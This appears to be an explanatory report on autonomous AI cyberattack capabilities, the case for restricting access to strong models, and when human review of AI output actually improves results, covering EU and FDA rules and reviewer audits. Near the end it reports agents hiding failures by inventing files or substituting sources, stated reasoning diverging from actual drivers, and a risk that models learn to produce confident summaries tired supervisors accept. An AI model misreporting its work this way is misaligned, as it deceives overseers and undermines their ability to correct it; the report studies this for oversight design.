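The models' safeguards were off, so the result doesn't show what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer. According to AISI, in April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier test, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, and succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

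When only the final result counts, small improvements at each step can look like a threshold, so a jump like this doesn't require a sudden change in the model's underlying skill. By the formula from the previous section, an agent that gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time will finish about 3% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish 72%.

Other tests of the same models show a more gradual improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in one set, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. On a second set of tests, the average success rate was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. To match GPT-6 Astra on that set, a person working with GPT-5.6 Sol would have to turn about 44% of its failed attempts into successes without spoiling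 any of the others.

Neither test included people, so it is unknown whether anyone could do that. An experienced security specialist might get GPT-5.6 Sol past the few steps where it kept failing, or might break into the network with no AI at all. AISI's result shows a threshold for models working alone, and a skilled team may not face the same one.

Autonomy still increases the danger because it removes the limit of human time, which is also why people can't reliably check 10,000 cases a day. If a specialist with a weaker model needs 40 hours to break into a network, breaking into 1,000 networks would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 specialists working for a year. At the median cost in AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra would do it for $168,000, although real networks have defenders and differ from the test in other ways. Restricting access to the strongest models may therefore prevent attacks on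 a thousand networks even if it doesn't stop an expert from attacking one.

OpenAI uses this distinction in its rules. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. A model that needs an expert at every difficult step would fall below that level, however much it helped the expert.

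### The arguments for and against restriction

Anthropic's main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. The company limited access to Mythos Preview so that the partners in Project Glasswing could strengthen existing software first, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. By June, those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That is a large benefit if the partners can also fix the flaws, though AISI's experience suggests that experienced engineers will be the bottleneck.

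Restricting access to the strongest models delays the spread of their abilities for only a limited time, because open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by months. AISI warns that the lag it measured earlier doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in cyber ability. The delay would be longer if those abilities turn out to be hard to copy.

Others want to limit the number of capable attackers. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers keep improving their models' cyber abilities but avoid enabling new would-be attackers. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, makes a similar case because such tools could make it easier to engineer dangerous pathogens. The studies of novices support this argument most strongly for work done entirely on a computer, where people without expertise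 depend on the model for most of what they can do.

Safeguards on public models are an alternative to denying access, but the evidence on them is mixed. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' study, almost 90% of participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with safeguards. Both studies used models from 2025, so they don't show how well the newer safeguards on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra work.

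Fort, however, argues that treating a restricted model as essential could make a critical defensive ability depend on one company's service and discourage organisations from using tools they can already get. The US government's shutdown of Mythos 5 in June shows the risk of such dependence, because users had to wait for official approval to get the model back. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model on a company's own server in the same way.

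The worry that restriction weakens excluded defenders is harder to reconcile with Fort's other claims. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he argues that the ability to defend software was never exclusive to Mythos, and if so, defenders without it lose little. Supporters of restriction have the opposite problem, because the further ahead the restricted model is, the more it would have helped the companies and hospitals that can't use it.

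Vetting can ease this conflict by giving defenders the model while withholding it from attackers, but only for the defenders who get access. About 200 partners can repair software that millions of organisations use, but each organisation still has to install the repairs. Once a repair is published, anyone can see which code was at fault, and Fort's tests suggest that some small models can then recognise the problem. The organisations most at risk are probably those that install updates slowly, and many of them have neither access to the strongest models nor the staff to make good use of weaker ones.

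## What makes human oversight change outcomes

Organisations that can use a frontier system often still want a person to review its answers. If the system is more accurate alone than with its reviewer, the review makes results worse. A reviewer who accepts every answer doesn't change the results.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$, and a reviewer corrects a share $f$ of its errors and spoils a share $s$ of its right answers. Review raises accuracy only if

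$$\frac{f}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The ratio has to exceed 4 for a model that is right 80% of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time.

### Reasons for review besides accuracy

One reason to keep a reviewer is that somebody should be responsible when things go wrong, but doctors may not want to be that person. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that American provider groups are lobbying to make technology companies responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in saying so, but blaming a doctor who had no time or information to catch an error won't prevent the next one. The law can also hold a hospital or developer liable without anyone reading each answer, so responsibility alone doesn't justify reviewing every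 case.

People may also want the right to appeal a decision to a human. Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit claims with 92% accuracy, and 400 of its 800 errors are wrongful refusals. If half of those 400 applicants appeal and caseworkers correct 80% of those decisions, 160 people get money they were owed. The caseworkers read only the appeals, and applicants can supply facts the system lacked. But people can only contest errors they notice, and a woman whose cancer a system missed on a mammogram doesn't know she has anything to appeal.

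A stronger argument for checking cases in advance is that a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose a system is right in 9,900 of 10,000 cases, and 10 of its 100 errors are severe, each as harmful as 50 ordinary ones. A reviewer corrects 30% of each kind but introduces ordinary errors into 1% of the right answers. Accuracy falls from 99% to 98.3%, because the reviewer fixes 30 errors and introduces 99. Total harm, counted in ordinary errors, still falls from 590 to 512. But if two of the 99 new errors were severe, total harm would be 610, which is worse than with no review.

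A score can leave out what matters to the person affected. A treatment plan may score perfectly and still be wrong for a patient who would rather live a shorter time at home than a longer time in hospital. A doctor can learn this by asking the patient, but the model might also adjust its plan if the doctor told it. A reviewer may also impose their own preferences instead of the patient's. An organisation can check how often reviewers add missing information by asking for a reason with each override and counting how many cite a fact or preference that the model didn't have.

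### Synergy as evidence of a reliable process

Ferrario and colleagues ask when a patient or regulator is justified in accepting an answer that a person and a model produced together. They start from *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. On this view, synergy in past cases is evidence that this way of working is reliable, and that either the person or the model would have been less reliable alone.

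A process can be reliable without synergy, which occurs when a person and an AI system perform better together than either does alone. A doctor who always deferred to a perfect AI system couldn't improve on its results, but the process would still be very reliable. Synergy isn't sufficient for reliability either, because two poor partners can form a team that is only slightly better. Other evidence of reliability includes tests on new groups of patients, staff training, monitoring for errors and control over updates to the model.

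This gives an organisation a good reason to look beyond a single score, but it supports human review less than it might seem to. By the same standard, people can be justified in accepting the answers of an autonomous system with a long record of being right. If that record is better than the supervised system's, it is evidence against using a supervisor. A record of synergy is also specific to a task, model and way of working, so a hospital that changes its model has to collect much of the evidence again.

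### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and many medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

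- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

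None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. The EU amended the Act in July and postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (National Law Review). Medical AI may end up under different rules, since the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the EU's medical device law the primary framework for it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

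Article 14 describes conditions under which oversight could work, but sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Awareness of automation bias may not help much. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a course on evaluating AI answers critically, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The July amendment also relaxed a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure it is sufficient.

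In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software for clinicians depending partly on whether they can review its advice. Such software isn't a medical device if it meets four legal criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, must work from medical information, and must support a clinician's judgement instead of replacing it. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician doesn't rely primarily on them.

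To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe their data, methods and test results in plain language, and show what is missing or unknown for the individual patient. The agency excludes urgent decisions because clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a tool that predicts future heart problems from ordinary records, but it would regulate one that predicts them for the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't said how urgent a decision has to be for the exclusion to apply.

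The FDA's approach accounts for time pressure, which Article 14 doesn't mention. But the criterion concerns what developers intend and what information they supply, so a tool could meet it even if busy clinicians never read the explanation. The agency does say some developers may need to test how people use their product.

The FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI. A discussion paper from August 2026 would rate each function on how independently it acts, from giving information to full autonomy, and on how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The agency's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper also raises the possibility of stricter controls on tools for patients, because people with little expertise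 may not recognise errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Whether people can do what the rules ask

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded from research on human judgement that people can't perform the oversight these policies require. The policies may even do harm, because having a person nominally in charge makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, and that person can then take the blame. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start.

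The clinical evidence supports the weaker conclusion that some people can oversee some models, and that how well they do depends partly on their employer. Doctors improved on their AI tool's performance in three of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed. At Penda Health, the reduction in treatment errors was three times as large after managers coached staff and made the software faster.

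A poor check may be better than none, but only if the staff correct more errors than they introduce, which is the sort of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. Without an oversight rule, an agency might keep the faulty algorithm and dismiss the staff. If the public review Green proposes takes a year, the evidence may describe a model that the agency no longer uses.

### Why agents are harder to supervise

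People supervising AI agents face additional problems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts with speed and volume. An agent produces plans, reasoning and instructions to other software faster than anyone can review them. If it takes 400 actions an hour, its supervisor has nine seconds for each.

Even with extra time, supervisors would find much of the record hard to interpret because it is dense, spread across many components, and may not show why the agent changed its plan. An agent's stated reasoning can also differ from what drove its actions. The supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the job finished and has to keep approving requests until it is. Many people eventually stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that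 code was correct if it passed its tests.

They also warn that if developers count careless approvals as successes and train on them, later models may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that tired people accept.

Mitchell and colleagues review other research without running an experiment, and they present the training problem only as a possibility. Some of their evidence comes from self-reports, or from people using AI to write essays rather than supervising it. Their broadest claim, that overseeing AI weakens the skills it requires, therefore goes further than the evidence. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no lasting skill loss. The argument about speed and volume is much stronger, because nobody can carefully read 400 actions an hour.

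One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This is a good reply for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. For much other work, people may well learn to ignore individual steps and check the result.

### Design measures and their evidence

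Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 countermeasures, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is for people to record their own judgement before they see the model's. This stops the model's answer from shaping theirs, and lets an auditor see what the person added. But the doctors in the reanalysed clinical studies all committed to an answer first, and they still often rejected good advice. Campagner and colleagues associate that error with self-anchoring, an attachment to one's own first answer, and writing the answer down could strengthen that attachment. Recording a full judgement also takes the time that AI was meant to save, so an organisation might do it only for a random sample of cases.

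Sending people the cases where they add most requires knowing which cases those are. Choosing them based on the model's confidence did little for the strongest tuberculosis systems and gained only four questions out of 952 with GPT-5-mini. Organisations can also choose cases by what is at stake, for example by requiring approval before an agent makes payments or deletes data, regardless of its confidence.

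Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study became less accurate when they saw uncertain predictions, even though showing a model's uncertainty should direct attention to its weakest answers. Explanations can increase deference, because people may take fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Berger and colleagues' comparison suggests that explanations are most harmful when people never learn whether the answer was right. Showing where independent sources disagree may work better, although two models often make the same errors. When an agent does the work, software can compare the agent's summary with the log of its actions and show the supervisor only the discrepancies.

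Planting known errors in a model's output lets an organisation measure how many a reviewer catches. If a model is wrong once in 100 cases, a reviewer has to check about 10,000 cases to meet 100 real errors, whereas 100 planted errors can be spread over far fewer cases. Planting errors should also keep reviewers attentive, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters probably became careless because their checks never found anything. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss planted errors could be given a break or retraining. However, reviewers who expect planted errors may reject more right answers, and the organisation has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones, or the reviewer's score will be too high.

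Limiting how much each person reviews can reduce the number of errors they catch. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong. In six hours, a reviewer can skim 720 answers at 30 seconds each or read 60 at six minutes each. If skimming catches 10% of errors and careful reading catches 60%, skimming finds 3.6 errors and careful reading finds 1.8. Careful reading finds more only if over 10% of the chosen answers are wrong, which is twice the average. A limit on volume therefore needs a good way to choose cases, or software that first checks whatever requires no judgement. The three human checkpoints in Zhu and colleagues' study kept the volume low, but the effect of the checkpoints alone could have been due to chance.

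Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve the skill people need to find errors. Trials have found different amounts of skill loss, and none measured whether practice makes people better at correcting a model. Such practice seems a reasonable precaution where a hospital relies on its doctors' corrections, but work is slower on the days they practice without AI.

### Auditing oversight from logs

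An organisation can find out whether its reviewers change outcomes if it records the model's answer, the final decision and the time spent, and later learns the right answer. The invented figures below are for three reviewers who each handled 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The model got 900 of each reviewer's cases right.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides | 45 | 5 | 60 |
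| Harmful overrides | 15 | 1 | 80 |
| Missed errors | 55 | 95 | 40 |
| Net correction | +30 | +4 | −20 |
| Final accuracy | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.0% |
| Average time per case | 90 seconds | 8 seconds | 150 seconds |

Reviewer C works hardest and catches the most errors, but patients would be better off without C's review. Reviewer B is right in five of six overrides, the best rate of the three, but changes almost nothing. A manager who looked only at errors caught, or only at how often overrides were right, would reward the wrong reviewer. Only Reviewer A clearly helps, adding 30 right answers in 25 hours of review, or one every 50 minutes.

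A's value depends on how accurate the model is. A corrects 45% of the model's errors and spoils about 1.7% of its right answers, a ratio of 27. With a model that is 90% accurate, A improves the results as long as that ratio exceeds 9. If the hospital switched to a model with 98% accuracy and A's habits stayed the same, A would correct 9 errors per 1,000 cases and introduce about 16. The hospital would therefore need to repeat the audit every time it changed models.

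Missed errors are the hardest to count because nobody rechecks most of the answers a reviewer accepts. Independent experts can grade a random sample of these answers without seeing the reviewer's decision. For Reviewer A, a sample of 200 accepted answers should contain about 12 errors. That would put the true error rate between roughly 3% and 10%, so only large differences between reviewers would show up. Samples also need extra cases where an error would be severe, since 200 random answers may include none.

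When it takes months to learn whether decisions were right, Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching how reviewers behave. Reviewers may have stopped thinking if they spend less and less time on cases but approve just as many, or if they no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, because people also speed up with experience and should overrule a better model less often. Staff who know that managers track their time can leave a case open while they do something else. The records are also a form of surveillance that managers could later use against staff.

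### A weaker model people can check, or a stronger one they can't

Suppose a hospital can choose between a weaker model whose work its doctors can follow and a stronger model whose work they can't. On past cases, the doctors and the weaker model together were right 90% of the time, and the stronger model alone was right 95% of the time. Choosing the weaker model would then mean 50 more wrong answers per 1,000 patients. Those errors would harm patients just as much as if nobody had reviewed their cases, and it would be hard to justify the harm to them by saying that doctors could follow the model's reasoning. Doctors also may not check the model's work. Clinicians at Penda could read the tool's reason for every red warning but still left many valid warnings unresolved.

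The main argument for the weaker model is that the stronger model's 95% accuracy was measured on past cases. A new scanner or a different group of patients could make the stronger model fail in ways nobody notices. Suppose its accuracy then fell to 60%, while doctors working with the weaker model noticed the problem and stayed at 90%. The stronger model would still be more accurate overall unless its accuracy was that low more than a seventh of the time. So under these assumptions, the hospital should prefer the stronger model if it can detect such failures reasonably quickly, for example by having experts regularly grade a sample of the model's answers. Such monitoring protects patients less well when errors take years to appear, or when a single error could be catastrophic.

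Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or substituting sources. A supervisor who can't follow the work may miss these failures, which could also inflate the agent's measured accuracy. This is a reason to give a stronger system's results more weight when people or software can confirm them independently.

A stronger model isn't always harder to check. When OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a computer could check every step, no matter how few people could follow the argument. A doctor can't get a formal proof of a diagnosis, but could ask a stronger model to name a test that would show whether the model's diagnosis is wrong. The doctor could then order the test and read the result without following the model's reasoning.
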